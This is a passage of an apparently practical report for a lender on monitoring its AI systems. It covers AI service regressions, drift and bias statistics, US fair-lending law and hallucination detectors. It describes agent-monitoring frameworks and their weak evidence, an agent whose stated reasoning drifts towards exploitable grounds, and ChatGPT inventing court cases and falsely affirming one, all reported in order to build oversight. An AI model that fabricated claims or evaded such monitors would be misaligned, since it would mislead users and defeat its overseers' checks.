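| Output corruption | 25 August to 2 September | A wrong setting produced, for instance, Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug | Late August; rolled back on 4 and 12 September | The software that picks the next word sometimes dropped the most probable one |

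The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used the coding tool Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

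Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why none of this caught the faults:

- The evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake.
- The evaluations were noisy, and Anthropic relied on them too heavily.
- Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports didn't point to one cause.
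- Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.
- Nobody had a clear way to connect complaints to recent changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't at once link them to that day's traffic change.

Averaging makes such faults very hard to see. Suppose 90% of answers normally pass a test, but only 80% pass when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.08 points, and detecting that reliably would take about a million test answers. If the log records which type of server handled each request, about 200 answers from each type would reveal the 10-point gap. The lender should therefore break down its quality figures by model version, server region, language and anything else an engineer can change.

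Anthropic's remedies included using more sensitive evaluations and running evaluations continuously on production systems. A test on a correctly configured server would not have detected the routing error.

The lender can do the same on a small scale with fixed test prompts. It writes 300 questions with known answers from its documents and sends them to the assistant every night through the same route customers use. Because the questions never change, a change in the results points to the system or an edit to the documents, not to the customers. If the nightly results hold steady while live quality falls, customers are probably asking something new.

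Comparing the answers question by question makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose 285 answers were right at the baseline and 273 are right tonight. If the lender compares only the two percentages, 95% and 91%, a difference this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. But if 13 questions went from right to wrong and only one went from wrong to right, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 500 nights. Some answers change every night because the model's output varies, so the lender should first run the questions for a week or two to learn how much change is normal.

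Test prompts can detect only the problems someone thought to test for, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* showed in April 2026. Three changes had made Claude Code worse over the previous weeks. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and an added instruction had limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm in that instruction, but when Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. User reports led to the discovery in both years, so the lender should treat customer complaints as a separate way to detect drift.

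Software can detect some changes without statistics. Before each call, it can compute a hash of the prompt (a short code that changes if any character does) and compare it with the hash of the approved version. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) recommends this check and suspending the agent on any mismatch. It also recommends suspending the agent whenever the supplier changes the model, until staff have built a new baseline. That is sensible for an agent that moves money, but it would mean a lot of downtime for the assistant. The lender would do better to ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and test the next one before switching.

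The lender can also compare the distribution of live outputs with the baseline. Useful measures include the length of answers and the shares that refuse to help, cite a document or contain unexpected characters. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process after the postmortem. These measures need no labels and reveal gross faults quickly, but they can't be used to distinguish a better answer from a worse one of the same length.

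### Drift in what an agent does

The overall mix of an agent's tool calls can mislead because it also depends on what users request. In January, 80% of requests to the lender's agent are for refunds and 20% are for address changes. The agent uses its account-change tool in every address change and in 2% of refund requests, or 21.6% of all requests. If address changes grow to 40% of requests, that figure rises to 41.2%, though nothing is wrong. If the agent instead starts changing accounts in 6% of refund requests, which should worry the lender, the figure rises only to 24.8%.

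*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework for agents, deals with this by keeping a separate baseline for each goal. It compares an agent's recent tool use and order of steps with its past behaviour under the same goal, using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. For quantities such as response time, it uses the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones. The framework adopts a new baseline only if an agent's declared change of goal matches its behaviour. A drift signal counts as a reason to look more closely, not as a violation, and doesn't establish whether the agent had permission for a particular call.

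The idea behind MI9's drift detector is sound, but the evidence for it is thin. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. A language model wrote the records of agent behaviour, and another instance from the same model family judged the results. The 99.81% detection rate is for all of MI9's components together, so it doesn't show how well the drift detector works. The reported false positive rate is the share of detections that were false alarms, but a buyer needs to know the share of problem-free cases that were flagged.

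Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, documented this type of drift during the 2026 decline by analysing 6,852 of the tool's session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ (2026) reports that she found the model had shifted from researching code before changing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic hasn't confirmed every claim in her analysis, but its account of the faults fits the symptoms she found. Her analysis shows that customers can detect a supplier's change from their own logs.

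An agent's tool calls and decisions can stay the same while its reasons change. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but now for reasons an applicant could exploit. They propose converting the agent's written reasoning into vectors and measuring how far the recent average has moved from an approved one. They acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect how a model reached its answer, so a shift is only a reason for review.

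The simulation also showed that a common way of setting the alarm threshold can cause false alarms. It compared a baseline of 500 examples with a recent window of 100, using artificial vectors and no language model. The common method splits the baseline into halves and measures how much they differ. But averages of 250 examples vary less than an average of 100, so the threshold was too low and flagged about 90% of the sound agents in the highest risk tier. Resampling the baseline in groups of 500 and 100, to match the real comparison, removed the problem.

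Some researchers suspect that agents drift simply by running for a long time, as old messages fill their memory and small errors feed into later steps. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 multi-agent workflows. Rath measured stability with an index of twelve measures, including answer consistency, tool choice and how often people had to intervene, and used the first 20 interactions as the baseline. Half of the simulated cases of drift were detectable by 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones.

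All these figures are simulated, so they are weak evidence of how often real agents drift. Some of Rath's wording suggests field data, such as a remark that the longest observation windows span 18 months. Part of the result is also circular. The index includes the rate of human intervention, so systems with a low index will tend to show more interventions, which Rath reports as an effect of drift.

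Researchers have already begun to cite Rath's simulated figures as firmer evidence than they are. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) use them to support the claim that an agent without adaptive controls will break at least one of its limits within hundreds of operations. They do call the figures simulated, but they present them under the heading "Anchoring to observed data". Their own drift detector, which compares recent tool calls and transaction outcomes with a reference period, has not yet been evaluated empirically.

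The lender can check its own agent with a fairly simple test. In a test environment, an engineer gives the agent the same refund request at the start of a session and again after 50, 100 and 200 other requests, and repeats this over many sessions. If the later attempts fail more often, restarting the agent after a fixed number of requests is an easy remedy to try.

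## Detecting bias in adverse decisions

Before the lender can compare groups, it has to settle which decisions to count. US credit law offers a usable list. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The regulation's definition of an adverse action, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action*, covers:

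- refusing credit in roughly the amount or on the terms requested, unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer
- closing an account or worsening its terms, unless the change affects substantially all accounts of that class
- refusing a credit-limit increase that a customer applied for.

All three of the lender's AI systems can therefore take adverse actions. The scoring model refuses applications, the agent may turn down a request for a higher limit, and the assistant can refuse someone by accident. Under the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, published by the Federal Reserve, an inquiry becomes an application once the lender evaluates the person's details, decides to decline and tells them so. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* gives the example of a lender that tells someone it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. If the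 assistant declines a customer this way, the lender owes the customer a notice and should count the refusal in its approval statistics.

Approval statistics still miss some harm. The commentary gives telling a retired person not to bother applying as an example of illegal discouragement, but a customer who follows that advice never becomes an applicant and so isn't counted. An accepted counteroffer isn't an adverse action, so a group that regularly gets smaller loans can still have a normal approval rate. The lender should also compare loan amounts and interest rates across groups, and search the assistant's answers for discouraging statements.

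### Three measures that can conflict

The lender can compare the groups by approval rate, by the share of creditworthy applicants (those who would repay) it approved, or by calibration (whether a given predicted risk corresponds to the same default rate in each group). The table shows 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The lender approves everyone in the upper score band and refuses everyone in the lower one.

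| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Upper band, where 96% would repay | 600 | 450 |
| Lower band, where 80% would repay | 400 | 550 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% |
| Applicants who would repay | 896 | 872 |
| Of those, approved | 576 (64%) | 432 (50%) |

The score is calibrated, since each band has the same repayment rate in both groups. The other two measures still show a large gap because more of group B is in the lower band. Approving 150 more people from group B's lower band would equalize approval rates, but 30 of them would default. Among approved borrowers, 92% of group B would then repay, compared with 96% of group A.

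Better engineering can't fully remove the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a calibrated score can't also give both groups equal average scores among those who repay and among those who default, unless the groups have equal underlying rates or the score predicts perfectly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Write $p$ for the share of a group that would repay, $v$ for the share of its approved applicants who repay, and $t$ for the share of its creditworthy applicants who get approved:

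$$\text{share of defaulters approved} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and $t$ but different $p$, the left-hand side has to differ.

Comparing approval rates between groups is the easiest bias alarm to justify, because the rates are available immediately and don't depend on repayment records. But approval rates ignore real differences in risk. Comparing the share of creditworthy applicants approved in each group is closer to measuring what most people mean by unfair treatment, but refused applicants have no repayments to show whether they were creditworthy.

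Calibration protects borrowers from loans they are unlikely to repay, and the lender can check it on approved loans. But a calibrated score can still be crude. One based only on postcodes could correctly predict each area's average default rate while refusing every good borrower in a poor area. A calibrated score can also predict the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a score that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because less money had been spent on their care. Removing that disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

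The lender should probably use approval rates to raise events and calibration to investigate them. It can estimate the share of creditworthy applicants it approves by approving a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off.

### The approval ratio and the significance test

Many organizations use an approval ratio of 0.80 as their threshold. This *four-fifths rule* is a rule of thumb from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. Regulation B has never adopted it.

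Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 138 of 300 in group B. The rates are 60% and 46%, so the ratio is 0.77. A significance test measures how surprising the gap would be if both groups had the same underlying approval rate. With $\bar p$ for the approval rate of the two groups combined, here 56.8%:

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}} = \frac{0.14}{0.0326} \approx 4.3$$

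A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 samples. The next table adds a case with a much smaller group B and another with a full year of the lender's applications and nearly equal approval rates.

| Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 138 of 300 | 0.77 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 4.3 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 14 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.53 to 1.14 | 1.5 |
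| 115,200 of 192,000 | 28,320 of 48,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 4.0 |

With 14 approvals out of 30, the ratio is almost the same as with 138 out of 300, but z is only 1.5, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. A lender that used only the four-fifths rule would raise an event on this very weak evidence, while one that used only the significance test would raise an event over the yearly figures, where the gap is a single percentage point. The ratio measures how large the gap is and the test measures how easily chance could produce it, as the PSI and the chi-square test do for drift.

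The interval combines the two. Even with z at 4.3, it runs from 0.67 to 0.88, so the data clearly show that the groups differ but not that the true ratio is below 0.80. May's full figures, 9,600 of 16,000 against 1,800 of 4,000, do show that it is below 0.80, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.78.

The ratio of approval rates also hides gaps in refusal rates when most applicants are approved. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 94% of another, the ratio is 0.96, but the second group's refusal rate is three times as high. The approval ratio and the refusal rates are both worth reporting.

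### Checking every week without constant false alarms

A model that is fair at release may not stay fair. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict readmission, death and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023, across 1,739,666 surgical cases. Gaps between groups changed over time, both in the original models and in versions updated to maintain overall accuracy. When gaps had widened, updating sometimes closed them and sometimes made them worse. This retrospective study covered medical models, so it doesn't show how often credit models behave this way. But it is good evidence that restoring a model's overall accuracy doesn't necessarily restore its fairness, so the lender should recompute its group figures after every update.

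Frequent checking has a cost, however. If the lender runs a separate 5% test on each week's applications and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

Keeping the risk of a false alarm to 5% over the whole year means raising the weekly threshold to a z of about 3.3, which makes the test slow to catch small, lasting gaps. With the lender's volumes, a gap of 3 percentage points typically produces a weekly z of 1.7, so the stricter test would take about 20 weeks on average to catch it.

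A sequential test, which accumulates evidence from week to week, does much better. The lender can adapt the betting test described for drift:

1. Pair each group B applicant with the next group A applicant, without looking at the decisions.
2. Ignore pairs in which both applicants got the same decision.
3. Start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.06 whenever the group B applicant was the one refused, and by 0.94 whenever it was the group A applicant.
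4. Raise an event if the stake reaches 20.

If the approval rates are equal, the two outcomes in step 3 are equally likely, so the bet is fair and the same 5% limit on false alarms applies. With approval rates of 60% and 57%, the test needs about 3,200 pairs, or three and a half weeks. With May's rates of 60% and 45%, it would need about 370 pairs, or less than three days.

As with drift, the test needs regular restarts. Quarterly restarts keep the yearly chance of a false alarm under 20%. The test looks for a gap in only one direction, and each further group needs its own test. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) develops more general versions, including some for audits that select cases with unequal probabilities.

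### When the lender doesn't know who belongs to which group

US lenders usually can't ask consumers about race or sex. The main exceptions, described in the commentary, are data that mortgage and small-business lending laws require and data collected for a *self-test* of the lender's compliance. For most loans, the lender has to estimate group membership.

The usual method combines surnames with addresses. Say that 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and that a group B member is four times as likely as anyone else to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. If surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, the probability that the applicant belongs to group B is

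$$\frac{0.4 \times 4}{0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 1} \approx 73\%$$

Errors in these estimates can distort the approval ratio in either direction. In May, the lender had 4,000 applicants from group B and 16,000 from group A, with a true ratio of 0.75. It assigns each applicant to the likelier group, which misclassifies 1,000 members of each group.

- If the mislabelled people have the same approval rates as the rest of their own group, the lender computes 48.8% against 59.1%, a ratio of 0.83. The event disappears under the four-fifths rule.
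- If approval depends heavily on neighbourhood, the people labelled as group B, rightly or wrongly, might have an approval rate of 40%, and the 1,000 missed members of group B one of 60%. The computed ratio is then 0.65.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) analyse these errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. The lender can avoid the hard cut-off by using the probabilities as weights, so that an applicant with a 73% probability of being in group B counts as 0.73 of a member. But this understates the gap if the lender treats group B members worse than other people with the same surname and address. The lender can check its method on mortgage applicants, because it has their stated group on file.

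Even with perfect data, bias is hard to detect in small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, and the rarest might contain 30 applicants a month. Checking each characteristic separately can hide differences between combinations. Suppose the lender approves 70% of group A men and group B women, but 50% of group A women and group B men. If the four combinations are equally large, men and women both have a 60% approval rate, and so do groups A and B. The lender should choose a few combinations to check in advance, pool several months of data for the small ones, and tighten the thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons.

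### How much of the gap other factors explain

Group B may simply have more debt. To check this, the lender compares applicants with similar debts:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B approvals at group A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 7,500 of 10,000 (75%) | 1,050 of 1,500 (70%) | 1,125 |
| High debt | 2,100 of 6,000 (35%) | 750 of 2,500 (30%) | 875 |
| Total | 9,600 of 16,000 (60%) | 1,800 of 4,000 (45%) | 2,000 |

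If the lender had approved group B applicants in each debt band at group A's rate, group B would have gained 200 of the 600 approvals it was missing in May. Differences in debt account for the other 400. The 200 remain unexplained, and the gap within each debt band is too large to be chance. The lender can control for income and credit history in the same way, usually with a regression once there are too many combinations for a table.

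Deciding which factors are legitimate is hard, because controlling for a factor removes its effect from the gap even if that factor is the source of the bias. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest's refinancing model used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest hadn't tested its models for such effects. No court tested these allegations. An analyst who controlled for the college's default rate would have removed much of the alleged disparity from the measured gap. A lender should report the gap before and after each control, so that others can challenge the choice.

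Age needs separate treatment because Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use it, provided that applicants aged 62 or over do at least as well as younger ones. The young applicants who came through the price-comparison website may therefore have a low approval rate for reasons that federal law permits.

Lenders can also check for bias by comparing repayment between groups, though only for people who received loans. If 9% of group A's borrowers just above the cut-off miss early payments and 5% of group B's do, the score overstates group B's risk and the lender is holding that group to a higher standard. Comparing all borrowers can mislead, because one group may contain more very safe borrowers. For refused applicants, credit-bureau records sometimes show whether they repaid a similar loan from another lender. Applicants who got such a loan were probably safer than those who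 didn't, so the records make the refusals look less justified than they were.

### Turning an alarm into cases a person can review

A reviewer can learn more from comparing pairs of similar applicants than from reading 2,200 separate refusals. For each refused member of group B, software looks for an approved member of group A with nearly the same income, debt, credit history and loan request. The reviewer then looks for differences between the two that could explain why only one was approved.

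If the model alone made both decisions, some remaining input must differ, such as postcode or application channel. An engineer can swap that input between the two applications and rerun the model. If the decisions change, the input is a candidate for removal. If staff were involved, they may have handled the files differently. The commentary's examples of illegal treatment include asking a minority applicant for more documents than a similar applicant, and relaxing standards for one but not the other. The lender can find such treatment only if it records document requests and manual exceptions.

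The software also has to pair refused members of group A with similar, approved members of group B. Any lender with a cut-off will have near-identical applicants on either side of it, so a reviewer who sees only pairs in which group B was refused will see bias even where there is none. If 60 pairs favour group A and 55 favour group B, the pairs show little sign of unequal treatment, though a proxy could still be affecting applicants the software could not match.

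The stated reasons for refusal are a second source of reviewable cases. After a refusal, US law entitles the applicant to the specific reasons, and the lender has 30 days from a complete application to notify her of the decision. The CFPB requires the reasons to describe the factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. It needn't explain why a factor counted against her. One accepted method compares her points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed:

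| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Debt compared with income | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Income | 50 | 45 | none |

The applicant's refusal letter should give length of credit history and debt as the reasons. A letter that gave debt and recent enquiries would omit the main reason, length of credit history. Software can check every refusal for this mismatch before the letter goes out. In models whose factors interact, a factor has no fixed number of points, and different ways of estimating its contribution can rank the reasons differently. For such models, the lender can rerun a sample of refusals with the stated factor set to its average value. If the score barely moves, the letter gave the wrong reason. If staff refused someone who had passed the scoring stage,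 the reasons must come from the staff's assessment, even if the model considered the same factors.

### What US law now requires

*Disparate treatment*, one legal theory of discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Another theory, *disparate impact*, covers neutral-looking practices that harm one group more and have no adequate business justification. Regulation B had recognized disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to remove the doctrine from their rules and enforcement (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). A year later, the CFPB removed the effects test and stated that ECOA doesn't recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as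 proposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

The commentary now treats a neutral factor as unlawful only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to intentionally favour or harm a group. Disparate treatment remains illegal even without conscious intent. So a loan officer who unthinkingly asks one group for more documents breaks federal law, but a lender whose postcode variable lowers the same group's approval rate probably doesn't, if the variable's designers wanted only accuracy.

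The legal dispute is partly about the wording of ECOA. The bureau argues that the statute has no language about effects of the kind found in other discrimination laws, and that the original regulation relied on legislative history instead. Plaintiffs who sued in May 2026 answer that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* explains that they regard this as the language the Supreme Court used in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, its leading disparate-impact case on employment. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell statistical or bias-testing services to lenders. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National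 Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

The practical argument against disparate-impact rules is that they push lenders to take race into account. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association made this argument in its lawsuit. The objection has force because the quickest way to raise an approval ratio is to set a lower cut-off for one group, which would be disparate treatment.

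Supporters of the doctrine reply that discrimination now takes disguised forms, including in AI-based financial products. An intent test does not suit a model that finds its own correlations, because there may be nobody whose intent a court could examine. Lenders can also often narrow a gap by replacing one variable for everyone, without setting separate cut-offs for each group. The objection is therefore strongest where only group-specific rules would close the gap, and weak where dropping a variable reduces accuracy only slightly. However, choosing between models by their effect on groups still uses group data, and some opponents object even to that.

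The lender has good reasons to keep measuring. A gap is often the first sign of a proxy or of unequal treatment by staff. The Fair Housing Act separately covers home loans, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. States can also act on their own, as Massachusetts did with Earnest. Relying on the commentary in good faith protects a lender from civil liability under ECOA, but not under state law.

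Colorado moved the other way in May 2026, when it replaced its 2024 AI Act before the Act took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and concentrates on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). When an automated tool materially influences an adverse decision, the organization must describe the tool's role within 30 days (CFO Dive). The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

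New York City's experience with hiring tools suggests that disclosure rules do little without active checking. Local Law 144 requires employers that use these tools to publish a yearly independent audit with selection ratios by sex and ethnicity, but it sets no minimum ratio. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Rejected applicants see only their own cases, so it is unsurprising that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years.

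## Detecting hallucinated output

An answer can lack support in the documents the assistant received, or be false in the world, or both. Here are four answers from the lender's assistant:

| Answer | Do the supplied documents support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The late fee is $30. | Yes | Yes |
| A replacement card costs $10. (The price rose to $15 on Monday, and nobody has updated the document.) | Yes | No |
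| You can get a free copy of your credit report every year. (US law provides for this, but no passage mentions it.) | No | Yes |
| You can postpone a payment for 60 days without interest. | No | No |

A groundedness check flags the last two answers but passes the one about the replacement card. Preventing the error in that answer requires someone to keep the documents up to date. Flagging the true answer about credit reports is a false alarm if the lender cares only about harm, but correct if it wants the assistant to use only its documents. The lender has to choose between these standards before it can count false positives.

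Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose Friday's software update had cut off the document after the sentence allowing a 60-day postponement but before the one about interest. The text the model received would have fully supported the answer "you can postpone a payment for 60 days", but the customer would still have owed interest she did not expect. The lender should therefore also check a sample of answers against the full documents.

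Five methods are in common use. The delays and costs below are rough estimates for an answer of a few sentences.

| Method | What it needs | Extra delay | Extra cost | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | Answer, passages, lists of valid links and citations | Milliseconds | Almost none | A real figure or citation attached to the wrong claim |
| Entailment check, claim by claim | Answer, passages, a small model | Under a second | A few runs of the small model | Omitted conditions |
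| Sampling and comparing meanings | The question, the passages and the model itself | Seconds, if the samples run in parallel | About ten more answers | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Probe on internal activations | Access to the model's internals, labelled examples | Almost none | Almost none after training | Faults on topics unlike the training examples |
| Second language model as judge | Question, passages, answer, written instructions | Seconds | One or more calls to a large model | Errors it shares with the assistant, well-written falsehoods |

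### Exact lookup and invented court cases

Software extracts every amount, date, quotation and link from an answer, converts them to a common format (so that "$1,000" matches "1000 dollars"), and searches the passages for each. If the assistant gives a fee of $45 and no passage contains that number, the software records an event. Correct arithmetic can cause false alarms, for instance when the assistant adds three $30 late fees to get $90. The check also misses some errors, such as an answer that gives $30 as the late fee when the passage gives $30 as the fee for a bounced payment.

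Looking up a citation can reveal that a model invented it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief in a federal court in New York that relied on six decisions ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. A search of any legal database would have shown that the decisions did not exist. One of the lawyers had instead asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was.

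The volume and page number cited for one of the invented decisions belonged to a different, real case, so software that checked only whether a case existed at that location would have accepted the citation. The software also has to compare the names, court and year.

Looking up a citation can't determine whether a real case supports the argument a lawyer cites it for. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research tools that draw on databases of real cases. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, and found rates between 17% and 33% for products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tests date from 2024, so the rates may have changed. The lender's assistant could make the same kind of error, for example by citing section 4 of the real fee schedule for a rule that section 4 doesn't contain.

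### Testing each claim against the source

An *entailment model* is a small language model trained to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The lender can use one in three steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. For each claim, find the closest passages among those the assistant received.
3. Run the entailment model on each pair, and record an event if any claim lacks support.

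Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she can repay her loan early, that the fee is 1% of the balance, and that the lender confirms repayment within five days.

| Claim | Closest passage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early repayment is possible | "Customers may repay in full before the end of the term" | Supported |
| The fee is 1% of the balance | "The fee is 1% of the balance, except in the final year, when there is none" | Probably supported |
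| Confirmation takes at most five days | None | Unsupported |

The check catches the invented five days, but it may well pass the fee, even though a customer in the last year of her loan owes nothing. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, notes that entailment checks depend on how well the software splits claims and finds evidence. If the software turns "the fee is $30 if you pay late" into "the fee is $30", it creates a claim the assistant never made.

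Errors on single claims also add up. If the model wrongly rejects 0.5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, the share of sound four-claim answers that it flags is

$$1 - 0.995^4 \approx 2\%$$

For answers with twelve claims, the share is 5.8%. Longer answers will therefore raise the number of flags even if the assistant's accuracy stays the same, so the lender should track the false positive rate by answer length.

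### Semantic entropy

Sampling methods need no source text. They rely on a model's tendency to give different answers to a repeated question when it is guessing. The best-known version appears in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which builds on a measure that three of the four researchers had proposed a year earlier. It aims to detect *confabulations*, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, when a model was asked repeatedly, with identical instructions, which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one.

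The method works like this:

1. Put the same question to the model ten times, with the usual randomness in its word choice switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which rises as the answers spread over more meanings.

Say a customer asks how long a refund takes. Five of the ten answers give three days, three give ten days, and two promise the money at once. With $p_i$ for the share of answers in each group:

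$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy of ten answers would range from 0 nats if they all had the same meaning, even if all ten were wrong, to 2.30 if every answer had a different meaning. The lender would choose a threshold between these extremes by testing the method on answers people have already checked.

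Grouping answers by meaning is the main improvement on older entropy measures, which counted every change of wording as uncertainty. But the grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service, where some answers gave the exact date and others only the year. The software put them in separate groups and reported high entropy for a correct answer.

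Researchers mostly compare detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Three other methods scored between 0.687 and 0.698: plain entropy, asking the model to assess its own answer, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

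A long answer takes more work to check, because two versions may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had software split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to every question. Ten samples per customer question would mean a million extra answers a day for the lender. The lender could reasonably limit the method to questions about money and deadlines.

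### Errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among sampled answers, so an error the model makes every time gets the same score as a well-established fact. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit. The lender's 340 wrong answers about postponed payments all had the same cause, so ten more samples would very likely have repeated the error.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's main answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors where the sampled answers varied in meaning. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since the errors were selected for perfect agreement. Scores fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little,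 while these errors never do.

In the Qwen and Llama model families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, semantic entropy will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. The models in the study had at most 72 billion parameters and are now old, so the pattern needs checking on current ones.

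Long answers pose a related problem for semantic entropy. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long answers from four Qwen3 models and compared the first false claim in each run of false claims with those that directly followed it. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. A plausible reason is that once a model has written that a borrower qualifies for some invented scheme, its next sentences about the scheme are quite predictable. The study is a preprint on small models, and an average difference in entropy doesn't show how many false claims a given threshold would miss. As a simple precaution, the lender can still use another method to check every claim after the first flagged one.

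### Probes on internal activations

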